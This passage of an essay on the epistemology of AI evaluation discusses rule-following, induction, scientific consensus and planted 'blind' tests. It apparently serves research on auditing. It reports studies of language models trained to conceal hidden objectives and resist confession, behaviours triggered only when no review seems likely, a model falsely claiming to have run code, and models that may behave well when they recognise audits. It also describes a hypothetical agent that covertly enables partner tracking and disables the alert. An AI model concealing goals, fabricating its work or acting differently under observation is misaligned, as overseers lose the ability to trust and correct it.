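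A defender of the community view can reply that it was never meant to capture the ordinary idea of truth. If Kripke's sceptic is right, nobody can have that idea, and agreement is the best available substitute. Boghossian grants part of this, since agreement reached without collusion usually gives some reason to accept a judgement. He still rejects the view because it gets the meaning of almost every word wrong. This objection is weaker against Kripke's own version, which describes when people may call an answer correct, not what makes it correct. For the same reason, his version gives P1 little support.

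McDowell's own answer is that the paradox arises from the mistaken assumption that a person must interpret a rule to understand it. On that assumption, every interpretation would need another. If understanding does not require interpretation, someone who has learned to add can simply see that 125 is right. Critics reply that this does not explain what makes 125 right. Other philosophers hold that facts about meaning are real but cannot be explained in simpler terms. Kripke thought this view left those facts mysterious.

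Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but the quus argument applies to "plus", "horse" and "the culture grew" as much as to "harmful". It also applies to "accept", so a sceptic who says only acceptance is real still needs "accept" to have a definite meaning.

### Green and grue

Even when people know what their words mean, they have to decide which words to use in predictions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem with the word "grue". He called an emerald grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future time t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald that anyone has examined is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if all emeralds are grue, any that are first examined after t will be blue.

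"Grue" looks artificial because its definition mentions a time, t. Goodman answered that this depends on the words we start with. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if examined before t, otherwise green) would have to mention t to define "green".

Goodman preferred "green" to "grue" because "green" is better entrenched. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes entrenchment as a term's history of successful use in predictions. This gives a community's practice a large role, because people have actually used "green", while anyone who had predicted grue emeralds would have been right just as often so far. But entrenchment only guides people's predictions and does not affect the colour of the next emerald, so everyone who trusted "green" will be wrong if that emerald is blue.

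David Lewis appealed to the world instead of to practice to explain how a word applies to new cases. He thought that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that have them really resemble one another. Green things resemble one another more than grue things do, so "green" refers to green rather than grue unless its users do something to prevent it. He dealt with Kripke's puzzle in the same way, arguing that quus is less natural than plus because it combines two different procedures. Boghossian has objected that he sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people usually know what they mean by "plus" without working out which candidate is most natural.

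Other philosophers, including Richard Boyd, give more weight to causal structure and to background theories that people can revise. Emeralds are green because of their chemistry, and nothing known about that chemistry makes their colour depend on when someone first examines them. On this approach, an entrenched word can be a poor basis for prediction. People used the word "jade" for centuries before chemists found that it covers two different minerals, so a result about one piece of jade may not hold for another. This approach still relies on induction, because the theory that explains the difference also rests on past observations, but it lets people investigate causes as well as their own habits.

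Evaluators need such investigations because few descriptions of AI capabilities have much of a track record. "Legal reasoning" is an entrenched description of what people do, and someone who reasons well in an exam can often do so in an office. But the description's success with people does not show whether the same holds for a language model.

### What a test score extends to

Suppose a model does well on ProtocolQA, the test built from altered laboratory protocols. We could say that it can find faults in laboratory work, or only that it can find a single fault in a published protocol when someone has accurately described what went wrong. Both descriptions fit every answer in the test, but only the first implies that the model could find the faults when a novice makes two mistakes at once and misreports the result. More questions of the same type would not help evaluators choose between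 the descriptions, but a few that included novices' own muddled reports might.

The description "refuses harmful requests" has a similar rival, "refuses harmful requests that look like tests". Nobody knows of a cause that would make the strange description of emeralds true, but if a model can recognise tests, that ability could make the rival description true, so evaluators have reason to take it seriously.

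Patterns among models can also change over time. Reynolds reports a preliminary analysis by David Krakauer of how models scored on four benchmarks. A single factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after developers released models that reason at length before answering. Someone who had treated the earlier pattern as a fixed feature of language models would have been wrong, no matter how many of the earlier models they had tested.

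### Reynolds's audit

A developer's decision usually relies on several such extensions in a row. Reynolds argues that support for each of them separately does not guarantee support for the whole chain, and writes this "non-composition principle" as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are two inferences, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is C₁ followed by C₂. "Warr" means that an inference has enough support for its intended use. Reynolds accepts that Michael Kane's step-by-step account of validity can already accommodate this principle, and offers a procedure for checking the links between studies by different people.

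The audit starts by describing where each inference begins and ends, under five headings: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. If C₁ ends with a model's answers to exam questions and C₂ begins with an application's replies to lawyers, C₂ does not begin where C₁ ends, even if both reports use the term "legal tasks", and someone has to supply evidence that connects them.

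In an invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because neither study tested for missing cases. If the application overlooks a crucial case in 20% of requests and the lawyers check only the citations in front of them, a fifth of the memos will still be defective.

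Reynolds also gives a real case. Companies advertised legal research tools as free of "hallucination", meaning invented or unsupported content, because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated on more than 17% of queries. The Thomson Reuters tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of queries.

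Even when two inferences meet, the conclusion may not follow. Let B be a system's benchmark score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether the memo has a defect after review. Then

P(Z | B) = Σ P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B)

where the sum covers both possible states of the draft. Evaluators who know only how often reviewers miss defects on average have P(Z | D), which leaves out B. To see why this matters, suppose a high-scoring system produces 10 defective drafts in 100 and a low-scoring one produces 90. Reviewers catch 90 of the 100 defects, so we might expect one of the high-scoring system's defects to survive. But if that system's mistakes are subtle, reviewers may catch only 2 of its 10, along with 88 of the other system's 90. Eight defects then survive from the better system and two from the worse one.

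Averages can hide similar differences within a single test. When Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions, the median change in a model's overall score was under 0.7 percentage points, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. The average change per question, ignoring direction, had a median of almost 6.8 points. A later evaluator who cares about particular questions could not learn about these changes from the overall score.

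### The law firm

Reynolds's longest example is about an imaginary employment law firm in Ontario. A developer reports that its model scores high on legal reasoning. The firm wants to use an application built on this model to draft memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and how much notice an employee should get. A lawyer will check each memo line by line.

The firm tests the application on 200 past requests of each kind. Before anyone sees a memo, two lawyers list the authorities it should cite. A final memo is defective if it omits one of these, cites a source that does not exist, or cites a passage that does not support the claim. The firm also repeats the test with irrelevant cases added to the search results. It will treat a use as supported if no final memo cites a nonexistent source and the firm can be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of final memos are defective. It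 will treat the use as defeated if even one final memo cites a nonexistent source, or if the firm can be 95% confident that the defect rate is above 3%. All the results below are hypothetical.

| Request and search results | Defective drafts | Defective after review | 95% bound on the final rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | below 2.35% | Supported |
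| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | below 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Notice period, ordinary | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | above 5.90% | Defeated |
| Notice period, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | above 8.41% | Defeated |

The firm could reasonably use the application for termination clauses under ordinary conditions, but the result is little evidence of how well the application handles notice periods, although both belong to employment law, or of how well a later version of the model would perform. The result also doesn't confirm that the developer's benchmark predicts good memos. To test that, the firm would have to compare several systems with different benchmark scores. Reynolds calls the firm's study a "replacement" for the inference from the benchmark, because it supports the decision without using the score.

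Evaluators who use an audit may still miss a difference that matters. Reynolds also acknowledges that an evaluator can narrow a failed claim until it passes. Stating the claim before seeing the results makes this harder. Nobody has yet shown that evaluators who use the audit catch more failures than those who don't, and Reynolds recommends testing this.

### From single replies to an agent

The same problems arise when evaluators apply a guideline to a new type of system. Suppose the guideline for the request set reads: "Label a reply harmful if it gives the user practical help with secretly tracking another person." It was written for a chatbot, and raters have used it on thousands of single replies. The evaluators now want to use it to evaluate an agent that manages people's online accounts.

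A user asks an agent to tidy up the family's accounts and make sure he can always see where his wife's phone is, without her noticing. The agent turns on location sharing at step 12 of 40. At step 23 it turns off the alert that would have told her, and at the last step it writes, "Everything is set up." No single message contains advice about tracking anyone. In the terms of Reynolds's audit, the object has changed from a model to an agent with tools, the population from questions to tasks, and the outcome from text to actions.

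It is unclear from the guideline whether an action counts as a "reply". Someone could argue that the guideline covers only text, since every past label concerned text. Like the claim that "plus" meant quus, this reading fits all the past cases, but it is not bizarre, and the authors may have intended it. They may also never have considered the question, in which case their intentions do not settle it. Including actions better fits the guideline's purpose, because turning on the tracking helps the user at least as much as explaining how to do it. The evaluators still have to decide, and they should write down their decision before they see how the agent performs.

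Evaluators also have to decide whether to count steps or tasks. If the agent carries out 100 tasks of 40 steps each, and five tasks contain one harmful step each, then 0.125% of steps are harmful but 5% of tasks contain harm. A developer who wants to know how often users will get harmful help needs the figure for tasks, while someone designing a filter to check each action may need the figure for steps. The guideline also leaves open how to label a task in which the agent turns on tracking and then turns it off before the user can see anything.

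Other cases don't need a new decision. If the agent sends the user a message explaining how to hide a tracking app on his wife's phone, that message is harmful under the original guideline, even though the other 39 steps in the task are harmless. A panel that labels the message harmless because the task as a whole looked like routine account management is wrong, even if it is unanimous.

Once the evaluators decide that actions count and that one harmful action makes a task harmful, their new rule also settles cases they have not seen. They do not have to vote on whether the agent turned off the alert at step 23, because the log records it. Suppose all the raters skim the log, miss that step, and accept the label "harmless" because they assume the wife received the alert. P1 implies their label is correct, but the label is wrong under the rule they adopted.

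## When agreement in a community is evidence of knowledge

Nearly every chemist accepts that water contains hydrogen, and someone who knows no chemistry can reasonably treat this as evidence that it does, because the best explanation of the chemists' agreement is that they know. According to P3, passing a check shows only that evaluators accept a standard. But their acceptance might itself be evidence that the standard is correct, depending on how they came to agree.

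### What a consensus could make objective

People who complain that an evaluation rests on consensus often mean that it is not objective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* (2014) distinguishes several meanings of "objective", and consensus is relevant to each in a different way.

One meaning of objectivity is faithfulness to facts. A claim is objective in this sense if it correctly describes the world, whoever is looking. A room may feel warm to one visitor and cold to another, but its temperature doesn't depend on either of them. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a claim is faithful to the facts. As the encyclopedia points out, people could settle their disagreements by adopting the rule that whoever speaks first is right. The visitors would then agree about how warm the room is, but they could both be wrong.

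Another meaning is freedom from value commitments. Under this ideal, moral and political values may influence what scientists study and how people use the results, but not how scientists gather evidence or which hypotheses they accept. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot meet this ideal. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they must decide how much evidence is enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. An evaluator who wrongly calls a model harmless may help someone make a weapon, while one who wrongly calls it dangerous may deprive biologists of a useful tool. Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide whether to act on it. But Koskinen, in *Values and Objectivity*, explains that such choices arise throughout a study, for instance between a method that misses real effects and one that finds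 effects that aren't there. Consensus does not remove these value judgements, and if everyone shares them, they become harder to notice.

Consensus can help correct for personal bias. If one evaluator favours a test because she wrote it, colleagues who did not write it can overrule her. This works only for biases that differ from person to person. Panel members who all work for the company that built the model may share a bias.

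Finally, objectivity can be a property of how a community argues. The philosopher Helen Longino calls a method of inquiry objective to the degree that it permits "transformative criticism", criticism that can change what people accept. Consensus does not guarantee this kind of objectivity either. Two panels may adopt the same biology test, one after months of objections and revisions, and the other at the chair's suggestion, without anyone having read the questions.

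Koskinen has proposed that these meanings have a common function. When scientists call something objective, they mean it is safe to rely on because someone has dealt with the important risks of error from human imperfection. On this proposal, an outsider should ask which of those risks the evaluators reduced in reaching agreement.

### Longino's four norms

Longino, in *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, starts from a gap between data and hypotheses. Suppose people with more of a certain hormone tend to behave in a certain way. This is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that such hormones are causes and not by-products. The step from a biology score to uplift relies on an assumption too. People often make such assumptions without noticing them, and their values can influence which ones they make. Longino therefore wants others, with different assumptions, to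 criticise them. She sets four norms for a community:

- Venues: it has recognised places for criticism, such as journals and conferences.
- Uptake: its members respond to criticism, and their views change over time because of it.
- Shared standards: critics can appeal to public standards, which are themselves open to criticism.
- Tempered equality of intellectual authority: wealth and social position do not decide whom people take seriously, although expertise can, and someone who refuses to answer criticism can lose standing.

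AI evaluation does quite well on venues for criticism, since researchers publish critiques of benchmarks at conferences and reviewers criticize system cards within days of their release. It does less well on equality among critics, because a developer controls who may test an unreleased model and what testers may publish. METR needed OpenAI's approval to post its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an equally able critic without access would have had much less to say about the model.

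A community can meet all four norms and still be wrong. Longino admits that assumptions shared by every member escape criticism and may even grow stronger, because they appear to have survived it. Suppose all evaluators believe that novices fail in the laboratory because they lack information, when they mostly fail because they lack manual skill. The evaluators could argue openly for years about how to score ProtocolQA and never discuss this belief.

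She answers that the community should also invite criticism from outside. She distinguishes narrow justification, in which a claim survives criticism from every perspective within the community, from broad justification, in which it also survives criticism from every perspective outside. No community can be sure that it has achieved broad justification, because the people who would see the mistake may live far away or not yet be born, so its acceptance of background assumptions remains provisional. If a critic shows that an assumption lacks firm support, the community's members should become less confident in it, but they need not drop it unless it conflicts with their data, goals or other assumptions. Evaluators can find outside critics more easily than many communities can. For example, people who teach beginners to grow cell cultures could say at once whether beginners mostly lack information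 or skill.

Other critics doubt that norms for discussion are enough. Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, reports Alvin Goldman's objection that a group of creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals might meet Longino's norms on a generous reading. On a strict reading, evolutionary biologists who ignore creationists might fail them. Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson object that the norms make criticism possible but do not ensure that anyone offers it, so an account of knowledge must also address the theory that the community ends up with. This objection is strong against an account that relies on the norms alone, because a community of evaluators could follow them carefully without ever finding out whether high-scoring models help novices. But Longino adds her norms to the ordinary requirements of observation and reasoning.

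Her account also supports the sceptic less than its emphasis on community might suggest. Kitcher (2002), in *The Third Way*, reads her as holding that science aims at representations that conform to reality. Both compare such representations to maps. People's needs determine whether a map shows footpaths or rainfall, and how precisely, but a map with a river in the wrong place is a bad map even if every walker trusts it.

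Kitcher objects that Longino conflates two reasons for including more people. Sometimes a community overlooks the right hypothesis because it excludes those who would have thought of it. Before the 1970s, primatologists studying dominance concentrated on aggression between males. Women who entered the field then showed, among other things, that apparently subordinate males could reproduce successfully by befriending females. In other cases the researchers' results are correct but serve only some people's interests, as when medical research neglects infectious diseases that kill mainly in poor countries. Evaluators face both problems, and the remedies differ. Bringing laboratory teachers into the design of a biology test may correct a false belief about novices, while letting chatbot users help choose which harms to test may correct a neglect of harms that evaluators rarely suffer.

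### When knowledge best explains agreement

In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that an outsider who cannot check a claim may infer that it is true from experts' agreement, when shared knowledge is the best explanation of that agreement. Someone uses the same reasoning when they conclude that there is a mouse in the kitchen because a mouse best explains the squeaking, the chewed cheese and the small hole.

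To reach that conclusion, the outsider has to rule out other explanations for the agreement. The experts may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the truth. In 1956, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid their major disagreements about safe doses. They worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and thought the public could not cope with scientific uncertainty. Experts may also share a bias or have misleading evidence. Or they may be right by luck, like a person who reads the correct time from a stopped watch.

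Miller treats consensus as joint acceptance, in which the members of a group let a claim stand as the group's position and rely on it in their work. They do not have to believe it. Some eighteenth-century scientists used the theory of caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, without believing that the fluid existed. Consensus also does not require everyone to agree, since there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS despite a few dissenting scientists.

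Evaluators may likewise all use ProtocolQA because it is cheap, available and familiar, while privately doubting that they can learn much about novices from it. Their use of the test is then no evidence that it measures uplift. An outsider who sees the same test in several companies' reports may still take its use as an endorsement.

Miller gives three conditions under which knowledge is likely to be the best explanation. Each is a matter of degree.

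- Social calibration: the members mean the same thing by their terms and share basic standards of evidence.
- Apparent consilience of evidence: varied lines of evidence all seem to support the claim, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence against it.
- Social diversity: the people who agree differ in background, interests and sources of money.

The 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo shows how agreement can lack calibration. According to one historian, delegates could all sign its final document because phrases such as "family planning" were open to different interpretations. But members of a community do not have to agree about everything. Physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics implies about reality, but they use the same mathematics and agree on the predictions they derive from it.

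Miller requires only apparent consilience because experts can weigh the same studies in several respectable ways and reach different conclusions. An outsider would have to settle which way of weighing evidence is right before establishing that all the evidence really supports one conclusion.

### Many voices and separate evidence

Goldman observes that if a group blindly follows a guru, the group's agreement deserves no more trust than the guru's word. A second opinion adds support only if the second person is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.

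Suppose an outsider thinks a biology test is equally likely to track uplift or not. An expert who examines some evidence will endorse the test with probability 0.8 if it tracks uplift and 0.2 if it doesn't. One endorsement therefore raises the outsider's odds that the test tracks uplift from 1:1 to 4:1. How much a second endorsement adds depends on where it comes from.

| How the second expert decides | Chance of endorsing if the test tracks uplift | Chance of endorsing if it does not | Odds after both endorsements |
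|---|---|---|---|
| Examines separate evidence | 0.8 | 0.2 | 16 to 1 |
| Copies the first expert half the time, otherwise examines separate evidence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 6 to 1 |
| Always copies the first expert | 1 | 1 | 4 to 1 |

If a claim starts at even odds, one expert's endorsement might raise them to 4 to 1. The odds stay there if a hundred other experts simply copy the first. Three experts with separate, equally strong evidence would raise them to 64 to 1, assuming that errors in one body of evidence don't make errors in another more likely.

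Miller thinks that Goldman should look for independence in the techniques that produced the evidence, rather than in the people who agree. The techniques should have different weaknesses, as they did for the freezing point of mercury. People who divide up a problem and criticise one another's work are not independent, yet we often have better reason to trust their joint conclusion than the conclusion any of them would have reached alone. People who have never met, on the other hand, may all use the same faulty method.

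The philosopher Aviezer Tucker hoped to judge whether a consensus reflects knowledge without assessing the evidence. He argued that knowledge best explains a consensus if the group is large, nobody coerced its members, and no bias or interest shared within any part of it could explain the agreement. He thought different biases would rarely all push people towards the same view.

Miller replies that influences with little to do with one another sometimes favour the same mistake. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, medical researchers widely agreed that excess stomach acid caused peptic ulcers. A prominent scientist's 1954 paper had seemed to refute the rival theory, that bacteria caused ulcers. Physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to live in, and drug companies had little reason to support a theory on which one course of antibiotics would replace years of antacids.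 In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and then cured himself with antibiotics to make the case for the bacterial theory.

Tucker's argument is also weaker if a consensus need not be unanimous. If each of 100 people independently has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all accept it is about 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is about 98.9%. So if incentives make each person very likely to accept a claim whatever the evidence, wide agreement is almost certain and is not evidence that the claim is true.

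This also explains why Miller wants social diversity as well as varied evidence. He imagines that population studies, chemical analyses and other research all suggest that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, but that tobacco companies funded every study. A sponsor who rewards favourable results may get them whether or not passive smoking causes lung cancer. If the studies would have looked much the same either way, they cannot raise the odds that it doesn't, however varied their methods.

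Miller reports that Jacob Stegenga accepts that diversity often helps people gather all the evidence, but thinks that rigorous methods of assessment could achieve this without diversity, and that too much diversity could make assessment less disciplined. He may be right about people who can see every study, including unpublished ones. Outsiders usually can't, and who paid for the research is one of the few things they can find out.

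### How AI evaluators fare

Safety evaluators do not meet the calibration condition well when they talk about harmlessness. Bean and colleagues' reviewers often found the definition of harmlessness contested, so two teams can agree that a model is harmless but mean different things, much like the delegates in Cairo. Evaluators meet the condition better in the biology test, because they can say fairly precisely what they mean by uplift.

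Consilience, the agreement of independent lines of evidence, is a more serious problem. OpenAI and Meta both report results on versions of ProtocolQA, but because the tests are related, the results are not two independent lines of evidence that such tests track uplift. Several written tests by different authors are somewhat better, though they all test only written answers. For the request set, human votes and AI judges are not fully separate sources, because developers commonly build the judges to reproduce human labels. Judges from different companies also tend to share errors.

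Developers also run and pay for many of the tests of their own models, and they profit from releasing those models. Outside evaluators make testing less dependent on developers, but they may still rely partly on the developer's own scores, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer's staff and a friendly outside group both call a model low risk, commercial interest may still explain their agreement.

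Commercial interest is a less plausible explanation for agreement when the verdict is unwelcome to the developer, as when OpenAI put ChatGPT agent in its High class or Anthropic raised its estimate of alignment risk. Such verdicts don't prove impartiality, since they may earn a company a reputation for caution, but a developer that wanted only to sell its model would have had more reason to say the opposite.

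Evaluators' criticisms of their own tests meet Miller's conditions better than their reassuring verdicts do. Bean and colleagues relied on expert readers, while Desai and colleagues relied on the rankings that benchmarks produce, yet both found reasons to doubt the validity of many benchmarks. The critics also have different concerns. AI ethics researchers tend to study harms such as prejudice, while AI safety researchers tend to study misuse and loss of control, and each group has its own reasons to doubt current tests. For example, Fleisig and colleagues object to majority votes, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young object to questionnaires.

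The critics share some ideas, including a theory of validity from psychology, and academics can win attention by finding fault. Even so, an outsider currently has better reason to believe that many safety tests need stronger validation than to believe a low-risk verdict that depends on those tests.

### Giving a consensus official standing

Institutions do not always require Miller's conditions to be met before they recognize a consensus. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Their definition does not require unanimity, but the process must seek to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

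Like Longino's norms, this definition requires a response to criticism, but it has no requirement about evidence. Many product standards don't need one. Almost any shape of plug and socket will do, for example, if manufacturers agree on it. A standard for measuring uplift does need one, because agreeing on a bad test would not make it a good one. The definition also leaves someone to decide which interests are "important", and a developer with a standards department can sustain its opposition more easily than a biology teacher can.

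The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art. A widely used test can fail this requirement if "state of the art" means the best-supported method available. But if regulators and courts take the phrase to mean whatever the field currently uses, a developer could comply by using a test that nobody has validated. The field's acceptance of the test would then settle whether the developer had complied, but not whether the model was dangerous.

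One proposal is that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, should lead scientific consensus on AI policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the US National Institutes of Health set precedents by issuing expert consensus statements in their fields. A large conference could bring together people from universities and companies who would otherwise rarely have to answer one another. But if they had all read the same benchmark papers, their joint statement would show that they agreed without adding any evidence. Miller reports Solomon's view that consensus-building helps to spread information and give it public legitimacy, but does not speed up discovery or justify the conclusions.

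The case for an official consensus is mainly practical. A consensus gives critics a single public position to challenge, prevents developers from quietly changing tests after a disappointing score, and gives non-specialist regulators something to act on. Some decisions also have to be made before experts agree. Longino mentions estimates of how quickly the materials in a nuclear waste store will degrade, which somebody has to settle before building the store. She adds that acting on such estimates too early, without considering other ways of making them, could be catastrophic. She also says that advisory panels should not treat a run of successes as proof that one approach is correct.

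Once a standard is official, people may stop looking for alternatives. Kevin Zollman studied a related danger with mathematical models of researchers who share their findings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) describes his comparison of a ring, where each researcher communicates only with two neighbours, and a complete network, where everyone communicates with everyone. The ring was slower to reach a consensus but more likely to reach the correct one. In the complete network, misleading early results could persuade everyone to abandon the better hypothesis, leaving nobody to test it. Zollman suggested that something similar had happened with the bacterial theory of ulcers.

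Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner showed that his result depends heavily on the model's parameters. With more researchers, or a larger difference between the two hypotheses, the complete network almost never settles on the wrong one. Telling AI evaluators to share less because of his result would be rash, especially when they need one another's data to find mistakes.

It makes more sense to keep some evaluators working on different kinds of tests after a standard is adopted. A regulator could require ProtocolQA, fund a group that thinks it measures the wrong thing, and set a date for reconsidering it. The standard could also list unresolved objections and the evidence that each part depends on. This would make the standard look less authoritative, which is what the geneticists feared in 1956. But if they had published their disagreement about safe doses, readers would have known which numbers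 to treat with caution.

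## Planted answers and observed outcomes as outside checks

Evaluators can check a test without relying on experts' agreement. They can hide a known answer in the material and see whether the people running the test find it, or they can compare the test's predictions with what later happens. Both are outside checks because evaluators design them but don't choose the results, so the test has a real chance to fail. If P3 is right that passing a check shows only acceptance, even these checks can't show that a test works.

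### A planted gravitational wave

Physicists who followed Joseph Weber in searching for gravitational waves built far more sensitive detectors. The LIGO collaboration has two, in Washington State and Louisiana, and its partner Virgo has one in Italy. The detectors have to sense movements of about one ten-thousandth of the diameter of a proton, so noise can easily pass for a signal. According to LIGO's own account, the two collaborations tested themselves with a "blind injection", in which a few trusted members could secretly add fake signals to the data. They might add several or none, and they kept a record of what they had done in an envelope until the search was over. The analysts knew that there might be a fake, but not whether there was one or when.

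On 16 September 2010, both LIGO detectors recorded a strong signal of the kind physicists expect when two black holes or very dense stars spiral into each other. It seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so people called it the Big Dog.

The analysts had to work out how often noise alone would produce such a match between detectors. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (Abadie, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes how. They shifted one detector's data in time by more than a wave needs to travel between the sites, so any remaining match had to be an accident. (Weber had done this unintentionally when he found coincidences between recordings made four hours apart.) After 100 shifts, they had found no accidental match as strong as the Big Dog, but this showed only that noise would produce such a match less than once in 23 years. They then tried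 every shift in steps of five seconds on four months of data, which gave them the equivalent of 200,000 years of noise. They found five accidental matches at least as strong, or one in 40,000 years. Because they had searched six categories of event, they divided the 40,000 years by six, which gives a rate of about one in 7,000 years.

All five matches paired the Big Dog's own signal at Hanford with noise at Livingston. When the analysts left out the eight seconds around the event, no accidental match was as strong. They could choose whether to include those seconds. Including them was more cautious and made the discovery look less certain, but the signal was in the data either way.

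The collaborations wrote a paper announcing the discovery, a separate committee reviewed the work, and the members voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011 they opened the envelope and learned that the Big Dog signal had been planted. The vote was reasonable, since the members knew this was possible. Their agreement didn't make the signal a real gravitational wave, but the exercise tested the analysts, who detected a planted signal they could have missed.

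The analysts had inferred a pair of black holes in Canis Major, whereas the injection team had meant to imitate a neutron star and a black hole in another part of the sky. The mismatch came from the injection team's software, which used an outdated model of the wave and reversed a sign in the signal for one detector. When the analysts allowed for these errors, they recovered the right values. Planted answers can be wrong, but here the analysts had read the data well enough to expose the error.

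*Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence* (2010) describes an earlier, less successful exercise, in which a fake signal was injected while the ground at Livingston was shaking. A rule for discarding poor data removed that period, so the signal was missing from the strictest list of candidates. The analysts had planned to look for strong candidates among the discarded data, but they learned the details of the injection first, so nobody could tell whether they would have recognised it on their own.

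The possibility of a fake also gave people who had already made up their minds a reason to doubt their conclusion. Slides by LIGO (2017) describe scientists who hoped for a Nobel Prize and others who preferred to assume the signal was an injection and get some sleep. The exercise is a good defence against wishful thinking, but *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, calls it extreme in the time and effort it took.

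### Planted behaviours in language models

AI researchers plant behaviours in language models for a similar purpose. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a concealed aim, and four teams tried to find it. Three of the four found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). The result was encouraging, but the aim might have been unusually easy to find, and one model is not enough to establish how well such audits work in general.

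AuditBench, a successor to that study, has 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret geopolitical loyalties. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confession.

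An AI investigator questions each target model and finishes with ten guesses about what the planted behaviour is. Another AI model decides whether any guess is right. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Success rose to 58.0% with its best tool, which had a helper model write many different openings for the target to continue. Honesty steering, which changes a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, lowered success to 22.3%. The researchers had built this tool to help, but agreeing that it helped could not have made it do so.

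Success also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents. The tool lost most of its advantage on models trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing. A researcher who had tested it only on the document-trained models would have greatly overestimated it.

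Attempts to plant a behaviour can also fail. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, considered 13 of the smaller AuditBench models for their experiments. Only seven clearly showed the planted behaviour by criteria the researchers had registered in advance. If an audit finds nothing in one of the other six, the auditors may have missed the behaviour or there may have been little to find.

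### From planted properties to unplanned ones

Evaluators mainly want to find behaviours that nobody planted. Their success at finding planted behaviours is evidence of that ability only if planted and unplanted behaviours are alike in the ways that affect how hard they are to find. Physicists could raise the same doubt about the artificial pulses used in Weber's time.

By 2010 physicists could say what the signal from a merger should look like, because Einstein's theory predicts the shape of the waves. LIGO still warned that the first real detection might look nothing like the Big Dog, its planted signal. The first real signal, in September 2015, did come from a merger. According to a recollection in LIGO's *New Territory*, one scientist who heard of it immediately concluded that someone had injected a signal and forgotten to flag it. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an AI model's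 hidden aim would look like if it arose by accident in training.

Kane and colleagues tried to narrow this gap by testing one method on both kinds of behaviour. The method trains a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of its parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't.

The researchers first planted five behaviours in models. Each behaviour, such as failing to warn users about obvious risks, appears only when a model's instructions suggest that nobody will review its reply. Ten standard attacks could not distinguish these models from harmless controls, but the new method distinguished all five when it changed 5% of the numbers.

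Kane and colleagues then turned to behaviours that nobody had planted. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that make the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane's team changed 5% of the adjustable numbers, the model reached 64% of the fabrication level that full training produced, but 0% for the other two behaviours.

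This is better evidence of carry-over than another planted test. But somebody had already found the fabrication by other means, so it may be easier to find than behaviours that everyone has missed. The auditors also have to suspect a behaviour before they can write examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and that their audit finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance falls to

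0.2 × 0.42 / (0.2 × 0.42 + 0.8) ≈ 9.5%

If the audit finds planted behaviours 58% of the time but unplanned ones 10% of the time, the chance falls only to about 18%. Evaluators can learn only the first rate from planted tests. The second rate would be even lower if some models recognise an audit and behave well during it.

Planting works best when evaluators know what they might miss, because someone has to think of a harm before planting examples of it. In the request set, an outside team could test for replies that help someone secretly track a partner by planting 20 of them in a batch of 1,000. Raters whose guideline omits this harm would miss all 20, and their perfect agreement would no longer be reassuring.

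### Novices in a laboratory

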